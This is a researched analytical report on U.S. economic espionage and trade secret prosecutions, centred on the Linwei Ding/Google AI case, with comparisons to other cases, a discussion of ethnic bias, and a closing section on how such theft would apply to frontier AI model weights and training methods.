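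Ding resigned on 26 December 2023 and had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January 2024. Google referred him to the FBI on 5 January. Agents broke down his door at six the next morning and took his passport.

They then interviewed him without reading him his rights. Ding told them he hadn't tried to sell anything and had taken notes "only for my career". The judge later kept the interview out of the trial because Ding could reasonably have believed he was not free to leave. That statement might have helped prosecutors as much as him, since taking secrets for one's own benefit can still be theft.

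### From four counts to fourteen

The FBI arrested Ding on 6 March 2024. The original indictment, filed by the U.S. Department of Justice the day before, contained four counts of theft and none of espionage. In February 2025 prosecutors replaced it with the superseding indictment, which had seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secrets.

Ding's lawyers asked Judge Vince Chhabria, who had also handled Tesla's suit against Cao, to dismiss the espionage charges. At a hearing on 8 April 2025, Chhabria indicated that he probably would not. But he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

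Chhabria's remark was a suspicion, not a finding, and he let the charges go ahead. The suspicion fits the espionage counts better than the theft counts. An engineer who took the same files to Toronto would still be guilty of theft, but few prosecutors would treat slides praising Canada's industrial policy as evidence that he was working to benefit the Canadian government.

Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) reported that Chhabria rejected two of Ding's arguments about section 1831 in a written ruling. Ding argued that economic espionage requires a foreign government to sponsor or coordinate the theft. Chhabria replied that "espionage" appears in the section's title but that nothing in its text requires a government's involvement. Ding also argued that he could not have benefited a government without disclosing the secrets. Chhabria held that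 intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a government is enough, even if the accused never hands anything over.

A federal appeals court had read the section the same way when it upheld the conviction of Xiaoqing Zheng, a General Electric engineer. According to Midpage's *United States v. Zheng*, Zheng too had argued that he meant to benefit only himself, but the court found enough evidence that he also meant to benefit the Chinese state.

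The rest of Chhabria's ruling anticipated the outcome of Ding's case. Prosecutors had three theories of how Ding meant to help the state:

- he knew about China's policies on AI;
- he wanted to advance the country's AI goals;
- he planned to sell services to public bodies, as a Zhisuan memo of December 2023 indicated.

Chhabria found the allegation of planned sales sufficient for trial. But he thought it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit the state rather than to benefit himself through an opportunity the state offered, and he warned that helping China as a country would not be enough. A programmer may want Chinese companies to have better computers without meaning to help the Chinese government.

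The trial lasted 11 days in January 2026. Prosecutor Casey Boome told the jurors that it is not a crime to want to help China succeed, but that it was a crime to steal the technology and then offer to help a foreign government build it.

Ding's lawyers said he had taken notes to remember his own work, and that people in Silicon Valley often start companies while working for big ones. Prosecutors presented no evidence that he had sent the alleged secrets to anyone, or opened the notes after uploading them. His lawyer Grant Fondo said in closing that Ding had spent months apparently intending to do "stuff that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

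The jury took less than three hours. On 29 January it found Ding guilty on all 14 counts.

### Why the espionage convictions fell

Ding's lawyers challenged the verdict on several grounds, including that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. Lawyers on each side may dismiss some jurors without giving a reason, but since 1986 the Supreme Court has barred prosecutors from doing so because of race. Chhabria rejected the claim in June (Eslinger, 2026, *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks*).

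They also asked for a judgment of acquittal, which a judge can grant after a jury convicts if the evidence could not support the verdict. The judge has to read the evidence in the prosecution's favour and ask whether any rational jury could have convicted.

The theft counts easily survived Ding's bid for acquittal. On 29 June Chhabria wrote that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). The timing supports that conclusion, since Ding first spoke to Yuan, his future business partner, in the same month as his first upload.

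For the espionage counts the dates worked against the prosecution:

| Period | What Ding did with the files | Whom he dealt with in China |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to April 2023 | Uploaded the documents charged as trade secrets | Rongshu and private investors |
| May to August 2023 | No charged theft | MiraclePlus, a private incubator |
| September to December 2023 | Downloaded the copies to his own laptop, in December | State-owned companies, local officials and the talent programme, as well as private investors |

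The accused must have a guilty intention or guilty knowledge at the time of the crime. Suppose a clerk steals a laptop in April, meaning to sell it to a friend, but offers it to the town council in October. The offer doesn't show that the clerk expected in April that the council would get it.

Ding's slides on national policy came seven months after the last theft that prosecutors had charged, and his application to the talent programme about eight months after it. What he wrote in December about helping China, however strongly worded, was therefore weak evidence of his intent in the spring. At a hearing in June, Chhabria said it was "very hard for me to conclude that he had that intent in April" from what Ding did in September or October.

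Prosecutors tried to close the gap in two ways. Boome argued that a jury could find that Ding had planned to work with Chinese state bodies as early as May 2022, and that the later meetings carried out the plan. But Ding's reported messages from 2022 and early 2023 are about Rongshu, Nvidia chips and venture capital, and they show a plan to get rich from AI.

The second argument relied on the December 2023 download. By then Ding was already dealing with state bodies, so if the download was part of the same theft, his intention and his act would coincide. Molly Priedeman, another prosecutor, called the download one of several "different means of committing the same crime".

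Chhabria replied that the theft was complete by April, and that prosecutors had never told the jury that the download was itself a theft. Their position was harder to defend because all 14 counts in the indictment end on 17 April 2023. Fondo said the government could have fixed the problem with "a few sentences" at trial.

On 20 August 2026 Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in it. At most, he found, Ding had developed an intent in the last months of 2023 "to make money off the Chinese government".

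The convictions might have survived if the dates had matched. Chhabria had ruled in 2025 that a plan to sell services to public bodies could satisfy the law, and someone who sells a supercomputer to a state-owned company presumably knows that the buyer will benefit. But his August wording suggests that he found the evidence weak even for the autumn, and a jury that had heard the December theory might still have had trouble with it. The safest reading is that the mismatch of dates was enough to decide the case, and that the judge also found the rest of the prosecution's argument unconvincing.

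Ding's clumsiness also helped him. Chhabria called the scheme "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Adams and Brown (2026) argue in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude, like the timing, can undermine the proof of intent. The reasoning is probably that a man who drifts from one rejected pitch to the next is unlikely to have had a settled plan to work with the state a year earlier.

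Chhabria called it "the rare criminal trial" in which the government won a conviction without enough evidence on one element, according to Miller (2026), in *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*. Prosecutors can appeal the ruling, and an appeals court that disagreed could restore the jury's verdict. They could not appeal Fujian Jinhua's acquittal because there was no guilty verdict to restore.

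### The sentence

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. Each of the seven remaining theft counts carried up to ten years.

*Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. One figure is probably a mistake, since they differ only by a zero. Miller writes for a legal news service and attributes the amount to the judge, while Business Today compiled its story partly from Reuters, so $2,500 is somewhat more likely. The written judgment would settle the question. Both figures are far below the maximum of $250,000 per count.

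The sentence being one day short of a year may matter more to Ding than the fine. He is a Chinese national who had been obtaining permanent residence in the United States. Under immigration law, a theft offence with a sentence of a year or more can count as an "aggravated felony", which makes deportation very hard to avoid. Judges sometimes impose 364 days for that reason. The shorter sentence doesn't fully protect against deportation, because other parts of the same law can still apply. It also means the prisoner can't earn time off for good conduct, which federal inmates receive only on sentences longer than a year.

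### Claims that Ding worked for China's government

The day after the verdict, Roman Rozhavsky of the FBI said in the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that Ding had stolen Google's secrets "on behalf of China's government". The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, used nearly the same words three days later in *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026).

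Both went beyond the verdict, even while it stood. The jury had found that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state or knew that he would. Acting on a government's behalf suggests that someone in the government had asked him to. Chhabria had ruled before the trial that prosecutors did not have to show such a request.

Mahmood's April 2026 brief for the America First Policy Institute made the strongest claim, that Ding collaborated with Chinese intelligence officers. Neither the superseding indictment nor the Justice Department's announcement of the verdict contains that allegation. The August ruling did not overturn any such finding, so the claim is not just out of date. The people in Ding's story are a recruiter, a start-up chairman, investors, officials who promote local industry and managers of state-owned companies.

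The mistake may come from confusing two cases. The same brief opens with the aviation case of Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, and a reader could easily assume that an officer like Xu had recruited Ding. The distinction matters for security because a company trying to stop a foreign spy service would look for approaches by handlers, and Ding had found his own way to Beijing through a job recruiter.

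### The sanctions and the appeal

On 19 October 2026 the State Department announced sanctions on Zhisuan and four organisations linked to MiraclePlus. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), a repost of a Voice of America report, lists the four as the management company, two venture capital funds set up in 2020 and 2022, and a partnership wholly owned by the 2020 fund. The report describes Ding as convicted of economic espionage, although the judge had overturned those convictions two months earlier. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, wrote more carefully that Ding had stolen the technology "apparently to benefit Chinese firms".

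The law behind the sanctions is the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, signed in January 2023. It requires the president to penalise foreign people and organisations that knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets, and those that gave such theft significant support. The theft must have happened since the Act became law and must threaten national security, foreign policy or the economy. The August ruling did not prevent the sanctions, because the Act does not require a conviction and the beneficiary can be a private company.

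The Act lists possible penalties and requires at least five of them for a sanctioned organisation. The penalties on Zhisuan and the MiraclePlus bodies include a ban on Americans investing in them or buying significant amounts of their shares or debt. The Treasury put all five organisations on its list for partial sanctions, which is separate from its list of organisations whose American assets it freezes.

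The ban can do little damage to Zhisuan, which had two full-time employees and one part-timer in the autumn of 2023. MiraclePlus is a prominent investor in young Chinese technology companies, and losing American money could hurt it.

The public evidence against MiraclePlus is mixed. Ding applied to the incubator six weeks after the last charged theft, so it could not have commissioned the uploads, and prosecutors alleged that he deceived it with a false reference. But a MiraclePlus executive watched a video that, according to prosecutors, explained Google's technology. Its investor day featured a slide about replicating Google's platform, and the next day it published a profile advertising what Ding had built at Google. Its staff therefore had reason to ask where the technology came from. Whether they asked would bear on how much they knew, but MiraclePlus, unlike Fujian Jinhua, has not been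 tried.

Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Winning would clear him of the thefts but would not by itself lift the sanctions, which don't depend on his conviction.

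## How the outcomes compare

Four of the six American cases in this table have reached an outcome, and no conviction for economic espionage survives in any of them.

| Case | Charge | Result | Penalty | Time to outcome | Penalty for the recipient | State link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaolang Zhang (Apple) | One count of theft | Guilty plea | 120 days in prison; $146,984 restitution | 5 years 7 months | None for Xpeng | Not charged |
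| Jizhong Chen (Apple) | Theft | Not-guilty plea; no trial yet | None | Open after almost 8 years | None | Not charged |
| Weibao Wang (Apple) | Six counts of theft or attempted theft | In China; no trial | None | Open after 3 years 8 months | None | Not charged |
| UMC (Micron) | Economic espionage; conspiracy | Guilty plea to one count of theft | $60 million fine | 2 years 1 month | UMC was itself a recipient | Charge dropped |
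| Fujian Jinhua (Micron) | Economic espionage; conspiracy | Acquitted | None from the court | 5 years 5 months | Export ban since 2018 | Not proved |
| Kim and Jeon (Samsung) | Leaking national core technology | Guilty | 6 years 4 months; 5 years | Kim: 14 months from first verdict to retrial | None for CXMT | Not required |
| Linwei Ding (Google) | Seven counts of theft, seven of economic espionage | Guilty of theft only | One day under a year; about $189,000 restitution; a fine | 2 years 6 months | Sanctions on Zhisuan and four bodies linked to MiraclePlus | Jury found one; judge overruled it |

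The times for Zhang and Ding run from arrest to sentence, and those for UMC and Jinhua run from indictment to plea or verdict. Ding's appeal is still pending.

Prosecutors charged UMC, Jinhua and Ding with economic espionage and failed each time. Theft charges did much better, probably because American investigators can get the evidence for them more easily. An employer's logs record who copied a file and when, while evidence of a state link is mostly in the accused's own messages and in records kept by people in China.

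### Time and punishment

The four finished American cases took just under four years on average. Zhang pleaded guilty after four years and then waited almost a year and a half for his sentence. In Jinhua's trial, nearly two years passed between the opening of its defence and the verdict. Ding's case was faster, with both Ding and most of the evidence in the United States. A jury convicted him 23 months after his arrest, and the argument over the verdict took another seven months. Even so, Chhabria sentenced him more than three years after the last upload that prosecutors charged. Prosecutions this slow can punish the person who took the files, but they come too late to stop a recipient from using them.

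Zhang and Ding together received about 16 months in prison, while Kim received 76 months in South Korea. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Seoul judges found that CXMT had used Samsung's process, whereas no American court found that anyone in China had used Apple's or Google's files.

American prison terms for trade secret theft are not always short, though. The Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison* describes the case of Chenguang Gong, who in 2023 copied more than 3,600 files from a Los Angeles-area company, including blueprints for sensors that detect missile launches. Like Zhang, he pleaded guilty to one count of theft, but he received 46 months, nearly twelve times Zhang's term. The military subject of the files probably explains much of the difference.

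Gong's case also suggests how prosecutors can use evidence about China without charging economic espionage. Gong applied repeatedly to Chinese government talent programmes between about 2014 and 2022, and wrote in a 2019 email that he "took a risk" by travelling to China for them. Prosecutors did not have to prove to a jury that he meant to help a foreign state, but they argued at sentencing, where the standard of proof is lower, that his theft was the culmination of a long pattern of stealing for the Chinese military.

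### The people courts reach and the companies they don't

American courts reach individuals mainly when agents get to them before they leave the country. Agents reached Zhang, Chen and Ding on the day of their flights to China or the day before. Weibao Wang got away, and American courts have not reached the three engineers in the Micron case or Park, the former Samsung engineer.

Courts reach the Chinese recipients even less often. The longest attempt, against Pangang, a steel and titanium group under Chinese state control, failed. Pangang wanted to use DuPont's secret process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. According to Tromblay, its subsidiaries signed contracts worth $6.2 million in 2005 and $17.8 million in 2009 with Walter Liew, a California consultant whose team included former DuPont employees. The designs Liew's firm delivered contained features taken directly from DuPont.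 A jury convicted Liew of economic espionage in 2014.

Pangang's own case lasted 15 years and ended without a verdict. The companies argued that they were arms of the Chinese state and so immune from prosecution, and the question went to the Ninth Circuit twice. The 2021 decision exposed a gap between immunity law and the Economic Espionage Act. According to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, immunity requires the state to own a direct majority of a company, a much narrower test than the Act sets for a foreign instrumentality. A company's ties to the Chinese government can therefore be close enough for an espionage charge but not for immunity. The Justice Department eventually dropped the case on terms that bar it from bringing the charges again.

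This case closely resembles the Micron case. Both involved an outside contractor and former employees of the victim, and in both, American prosecutors won a conviction against the contractor but not against the state-backed buyer.

Huawei is the main exception. Davis (2026), in *Chinese Tech giant Huawei convicted of stealing trade secrets*, reports that a Brooklyn jury convicted the company on 10 of 12 counts after an 11-week trial and four days of deliberation. Frank (2026), in *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*, reports that the alleged thefts included source code copied from the network-equipment maker Cisco and part of a T-Mobile testing robot that a worker removed from a laboratory to measure. The trade secret charge was conspiracy to steal, so prosecutors did not need to prove a link to a state.

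The penalty could run to billions of dollars, but the judge will not set it until September 2027, and Huawei says it will appeal. Sisak and Neumeister (2026), in *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*, report the defence's argument that investigators had built a grand conspiracy out of isolated wrongdoing by a few of more than 200,000 employees. The jury rejected the government's broadest claim by acquitting Huawei of racketeering, but convicted it on most of the narrower charges.

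The American penalties on Chinese recipients in the table came from federal agencies rather than courts. Commerce cut Jinhua off from its suppliers, and the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and the MiraclePlus bodies under the 2023 intellectual property law. Foley's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* dates the law's first use to 24 February 2026 and explains that sanctions are appealing because lawsuits and prosecutions are weak when the people who benefit are overseas.

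### The espionage convictions that held

Economic espionage is hard to prove, but prosecutors have done it. According to The Next Web, they usually prove intent to help a foreign government through communications, payments or a documented relationship. In the cases that succeeded, at least one of these dated from before or during the theft.

Yanjun Xu's case is the simplest because Xu himself worked for the Chinese state, as a deputy division director in the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. A university in Nanjing invited a GE Aviation engineer to give a talk, in an email signed by a university official but sent from one of Xu's accounts. Xu then met the engineer under a false affiliation and asked him to export a directory of his work files to a hard drive. Belgian authorities arrested Xu in 2018 when he arrived to collect the material. An American judge later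 sentenced him to 20 years in prison, but the United States returned him to China in a prisoner exchange in November 2024.

Hao Zhang, a wireless-chip engineer at Skyworks, had a state university as a business partner, though he did not work for an intelligence service. He and Wei Pang, an engineer at the chip company Avago, began planning a factory in China in 2006, and Pang suggested naming it after the phrase "China lift BAW technology" (BAW is a type of filter used in phones). Tianjin University entered a joint venture with them and, according to Tromblay, advised them on setting up a shell company in the Cayman Islands to disguise where the technology came from. Hao Zhang told a university official that he should stay at Skyworks long enough to "master the technology". Judge Davila, who later sentenced Xiaolang Zhang, convicted Hao Zhang in 2020 and gave him 18 months in prison, so even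 a proved state link does not guarantee a long sentence.

Xiaorong You's case is the best comparison with Ding's because Chinese talent programmes were part of the case against each defendant. While still at Coca-Cola, she agreed with Liu Xiangchen, a Chinese businessman, to pass on secrets about coatings for food packaging. Liu was to arrange payment from a Chinese company and help her win awards from the national Thousand Talents programme and a provincial equivalent. After they made the agreement, she photographed the files in August 2017. She and the company later received millions of dollars in Chinese grants. A judge sentenced her to 14 years in prison. An appeals court upheld her convictions in 2023 but ordered a new sentencing.

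Xiaorong You's plan to get state money was part of the deal for the secrets, whereas Linwei Ding did not apply to a talent programme until months after he had obtained trade secrets.

The case of Xiaoqing Zheng, the General Electric engineer, is the most borderline. China selected him for its Thousand Talents programme in 2012, two years before GE learned that he had copied 19,020 files to a thumb drive. He sought partners and funding from Chinese government bodies while launching his own businesses. The jury convicted him of conspiring to commit economic espionage but, according to Midpage, acquitted him or could not agree on several other counts. Jurors had trouble with a private entrepreneur seeking state money, even though the timing of his selection favoured the prosecution.

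More recent verdicts are mixed. In November 2025 a jury in Rochester, New York, convicted Ji Wang of economic espionage. Wang had worked at the glass company Corning on optical fibres for laser weapons, a project funded by the Pentagon's research agency (Right Now Oregon, *New York Man Convicted of Stealing DARPA Funded Laser Research for China*, 2025). Three months later a Washington jury acquitted a former senior adviser to the Federal Reserve of conspiring to steal confidential data for Chinese intelligence (Berg, *Ex-Fed Adviser Acquitted Of Espionage Conspiracy Charge*, 2026).

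### The thefts that never reach court

Each of these cases exists because somebody noticed a theft, the company chose to report it, and prosecutors thought they could win. Detection was partly luck. Avago discovered the theft of its filter technology only when Pang's former boss visited him in Tianjin and recognised the technology in his laboratory. Google learned of most of Ding's uploads through an outsider's tip. A company that finds a theft may still not report it, because doing so can alarm investors or expose more of the secret in court. A company with large sales in China, as Micron had, also has to consider retaliation.

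Court records include only the thieves who were caught, which hides state links more than it hides theft. Suppose 100 engineers take files from their employers. Eighty act on their own, and their employers catch half of them. The other twenty work with a state handler who teaches them to avoid notice, and their employers catch only one. The court records would show 41 thieves, only one of them (about 2 percent) with a state link, although the true share was 20 percent. These numbers are invented, but real records probably also understate state links, since a trained spy should be harder to catch than Ding, who had an intern scan his badge.

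The scarcity of proved state links in these cases is weak evidence that the Chinese government is seldom involved. It is equally weak evidence that the government is behind most thefts, as some commentators infer. Prosecutors also look more successful than they would if they had to take every case, because they can leave out the doubtful ones.

### The objection about ethnic bias

Civil rights groups and many scientists argue that these prosecutions fall unfairly on people of Chinese origin. The table can't show whether this is true, because all its cases concern technology allegedly bound for Chinese firms. Counts of cases under the China Initiative and the Economic Espionage Act are more useful.

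The fullest count of China Initiative cases, in MIT Technology Review's *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (Guo, Aloe and Hao, 2021), found 77 cases with about 150 defendants, nearly 90 percent of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, and about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then. The low conviction rate is hard to interpret because the defendants include people awaiting trial and people abroad who will probably never face one, such as the three Micron engineers. The 19 cases are more informative, because they show that a programme the government had announced as a campaign against trade secret theft spent most of its effort on other things, including academics who had not disclosed Chinese affiliations.

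Anming Hu, a nanotechnology professor at the University of Tennessee, was one of those academics. Prosecutors accused him of hiding his ties to a Chinese university while he worked on research for NASA, but not of stealing secrets. The jury deadlocked, and in September 2021, after Hu had lost his job, the judge acquitted him on every charge (LexisNexis' *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted* (2021)). The same kind of ruling later removed Ding's espionage convictions.

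Law professor Andrew Kim examined 136 Economic Espionage Act cases from 1997 to 2015 in *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2018). He found that from 2009 on, about half the defendants were of Chinese heritage. About one in five defendants with Asian names was never convicted of espionage or another serious crime, roughly twice the rate for defendants with Western names. Among those convicted, defendants with Asian names received sentences about twice as long as those given to defendants with Western names.

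The difference in conviction rates is stronger evidence of bias than the share of defendants who are of Chinese origin. Nobody knows what fraction of all trade secret thieves are of Chinese origin, so a high share among defendants might reflect who steals. But if prosecutors demanded equally strong evidence against everyone, about the same proportion of defendants in each group should be convicted. A lower proportion in one group suggests that prosecutors charged its members on weaker evidence. This inference is less certain because prosecutors bring economic espionage charges, which are harder to prove, mostly in cases connected with China. Some of those cases may fail because the link to a foreign state is hard to prove, rather than because of bias.

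The US Attorney's office that prosecuted Zhang and Ding also prosecuted Anthony Levandowski over Google's self-driving files. He was sentenced to 18 months, longer than either of them, but did not serve the sentence because President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

### The reply from prosecutors and security analysts

The Justice Department has denied that ethnicity drove its choices. When Matthew Olsen ended the China Initiative in 2022, he said he had seen no sign that bias had influenced any decision, but he accepted that grouping the cases under one label had created a harmful impression. Prosecutors also point to the defendants' conduct, and every defendant in the table who has pleaded guilty or lost at trial had copied, kept or used files that belonged to someone else.

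Tromblay points to China's recruitment programmes, which have appealed to the loyalty of people of Chinese descent for decades. In 1979 Dongfan Chung, the Rockwell and Boeing engineer, offered his services to an institute in Harbin, and his contact there replied with an invitation to "join our hands together with the overseas compatriots". Tromblay also cites a 2019 report that 600 Thousand Talents recruits worked for American companies, and a 2017 Chinese law that requires all organisations in the country to assist with intelligence work. If Beijing directs its offers at one group, that group will appear more often among the accused even when prosecutors are fair.

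After the jury convicted Ding, FDD argued that the verdict should persuade prosecutors to pursue more such cases. Its analyst Jack Burnham conceded that economic espionage charges succeed less often than related charges because intent to benefit Beijing is difficult to prove. The August ruling overturned the conviction he relied on but supported his point about the difficulty of proving intent.

Tromblay's point about recruitment is a reasonable explanation of the overall numbers. It does not explain why prosecutors charged Hu, or Chhabria's suspicion that they would not have brought Ding's case if it had involved a different country. It also doesn't help in judging any particular researcher, because most people whom a foreign government would like to recruit are never approached, and most who are approached do not steal anything.

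AI laboratories depend on Chinese-born staff. The *Global AI Talent Tracker*, a study of authors at a leading AI conference by the think tank MacroPolo, estimated that 38 percent of the top researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. A laboratory that treated national origin as a warning sign would put more than a third of its best researchers under suspicion to find perhaps one thief. Such screening would also have missed Robert Maegerle and Tim Spitler, the retired DuPont engineers who joined Liew's project.

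The warning signs in these cases were things employees did. Zhang's downloads jumped just before he resigned. GE knew about Zheng's 19,020 files in 2014 and did not object when he set up a turbine-parts company in Nanjing the next year. He was still taking files in 2018. A rule about employees' origin would not have given GE any information it lacked.

Suspicion also harms security. A researcher who gets a strange offer from a recruiter in Shanghai is the person best placed to tell the laboratory, but is less likely to report it if that means becoming a suspect. A researcher who leaves for China because of the atmosphere of suspicion legally takes years of experience along, and CXMT paid very well for that kind of experience. Background checks and attention to foreign funding are still reasonable if they apply to everyone with the same access.

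### Silicon Valley's prosecutors in 2026

The US Attorney's office that covers Silicon Valley has made stolen AI and chip technology a priority this year. The OECD's *AI Trade Secret Theft and Espionage Cases Proliferate in Silicon Valley* says the cases mainly involve former Google engineers accused of taking data for Chinese and Iranian organisations. The entry is an automated summary of news reports, so it is better evidence of the office's direction than of its caseload. The Iranian cases suggest that the office is targeting theft for hostile governments in general.

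Ding's trial was the office's main test of the approach. According to Law360, prosecutors called a foreign policy expert to show that AI is a priority for the Chinese government, and an MIT computer scientist who testified about the value of Google's technology. A foreign policy expert can tell a jury what the Chinese government wants, but not what Ding intended when he copied the files.

In the next case, prosecutors can charge only trade secret theft and present any Chinese contacts at sentencing, as prosecutors in Los Angeles did with Gong. If they also charge economic espionage, they will need a message, payment or agreement with a state body that dates from the time of the copying. Charging theft alone is safer, but it will draw less press coverage, and the Justice Department has spent years presenting such cases as matters of national security.

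## How far the cases carry over to frontier AI models

The engineers in these cases took circuit diagrams, chip recipes and, in Ding's case, descriptions of the data centres where Google trains its models, but nobody stole an AI model. Using the cases to predict thefts from AI laboratories assumes that stolen model weights or training ideas would behave like those files, which is mostly true of training ideas but mostly false of weights.

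### Five kinds of secret

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the think tank RAND, judge how hard an algorithmic insight is to protect by its size, by how many employees need it, by where it sits (in code, in documents or in people's heads) and by whether outsiders can detect it. They add that an insight is worth more to a thief the longer it stays ahead of what others know. Similar points work for the other secrets:

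| | Size | Does a copy work by itself? | What else the thief needs | How long it stays valuable | Trace of the theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit schematic (Apple) | 25 pages | No | The rest of the system and its software | Until the next redesign | Download logs; a matching board |
| DRAM process (Micron, Samsung) | Hundreds of pages, or 12 in a notebook | No | A factory, machines, spare parts, experienced engineers | Years | Download logs, but none if the thief copies by hand; matching settings in the recipient's records |
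| Infrastructure documents (Google) | 105 documents | No | Thousands of AI chips, network hardware, engineers | Perhaps a few years | Upload logs; matching code or designs |
| Model weights | About 1 terabyte per trillion weights | Almost | Chips to run the model | Months | A very large transfer; identical weights, if a court can inspect them |
| Algorithmic insight | A few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code | No | Training chips, data, skilled people | Weeks to years | Possibly none |

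The lifetimes of the schematic and the infrastructure documents are rough judgments, but the DRAM figure has better support. Samsung had its 18-nanometre process in production in 2016, and the CXMT chips that prosecutors trace to it reached mass production in 2023, so chip makers can earn money from old DRAM know-how for a long time.

An algorithmic insight, like a DRAM process, is useless to someone who can't carry it out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A rival that obtained the method before its inventors published it would not have had a working model, but it could have improved every model it trained from then on. Samsung's recipe was good for one generation of chip, so a strong insight may be worth more to a thief than a recipe.

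Stealing a rival's training methods can save a laboratory a lot of money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that from 2012 to 2023 better methods halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that pace, a laboratory that obtained everything a rival had learned in eight months could train an equally good model with half the computing, saving $200 million on a $400 million training run. A typical theft would save much less, because few single insights are worth eight months of the whole field's progress.

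### Copying a trillion weights

Weights differ from the other four because they are the finished product. In an earlier study of how to protect them, RAND (2024) listed only two things that a thief would still need: the computing power to run the model and the model's architecture. The architecture is the structure that the weights fit into, and the thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

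Take a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, and a thief with a connection of one gigabit per second:

1 trillion weights × 1 byte = 1 terabyte = 8 trillion bits

8 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

The size is realistic. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot whose weights anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tunguz. At one byte per weight, copying them would take a little over six hours. Some developers use two bytes per weight, which doubles the time, and others use only half a byte.

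The thief could then load the trillion-weight model onto a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which together have about 1.1 terabytes of memory. Serving millions of customers would take many more servers, but a company or an intelligence service could start using the model the same day.

Jinhua had a manufacturing process, billions of dollars and a nearly finished factory, but it still needed its American suppliers. A similar ban would do much less to a company that had stolen model weights and already owned chips, because chips keep working without their maker's help. Export controls could still limit how many copies of the model the company ran.

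Chip controls should work better against someone who has stolen a training method than against someone who has stolen a finished model. Someone with only the method has to train a new model, which takes far more chips than running one, and has to keep buying newer chips to stay competitive. In that respect, a laboratory with a stolen training method is closer to Jinhua.

The size of the weights also makes their theft easier to notice. Ding's 14,000 pages would come to about 1.4 gigabytes at 100 kilobytes a page, and the same connection would carry them in 11 seconds. A transfer some 700 times larger should stand out if somebody is watching the logs, but nobody at Google was watching them in Ding's case.

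### Court time and the lead of closed models

A stolen model loses most of its value once anyone can download an equally good one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long that takes. For each major open-weight model (one whose developer has published its weights), it finds when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index of tests.

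On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before that date. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grows daily until someone releases a better open model. Other well-known open models came out 71 to 175 days after the models they matched.

Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different index and puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. The gap in hacking skills is wider, at six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

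UMC's, the fastest completed American case, took 25 months from indictment to plea, about eight times Raschka's gap. Ding's took 30 months from arrest to sentencing. If someone stole the weights of the best public model today and the case took as long as Ding's, the model would be worth almost nothing by sentencing.

So a verdict can't take the benefit away from whoever received the weights, and deterrence has to work on the person who copies them. In principle it can, because a prison term is just as unpleasant if the stolen model is obsolete by then, and prosecutors need to show only that the information was secret when the accused took it. But Zhang got four months and Ding just under a year, and an engineer who gets to China before being arrested may serve no time. That is a weak deterrent for someone offered the $100 million that Aschenbrenner imagined a Chinese laboratory paying.

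Because models are quickly superseded, a company that only wants to use one has little reason to steal it, since it could wait three months and get an open equivalent for free. Moonshot and DeepSeek would still gain from theft, because they compete to make those open models and a stolen model would give either company a lead over the other.

Models with dangerous hacking skills would also keep their value longer than 93 days, given Barry's figures. So would unreleased models, because Raschka counts from the date the public could first use a closed model, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

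Slowing a thief down works better than punishing them afterwards. RAND recommends physical limits on the bandwidth between the machines that hold weights and the outside world. A cap of one megabit per second would stretch the 2.2-hour transfer to about 93 days. That happens to equal Raschka's gap, so the thief would finish copying at about the time an equally good model became free. A cap would not protect an insight short enough to send in a text message.

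### RAND's attacker levels and security levels

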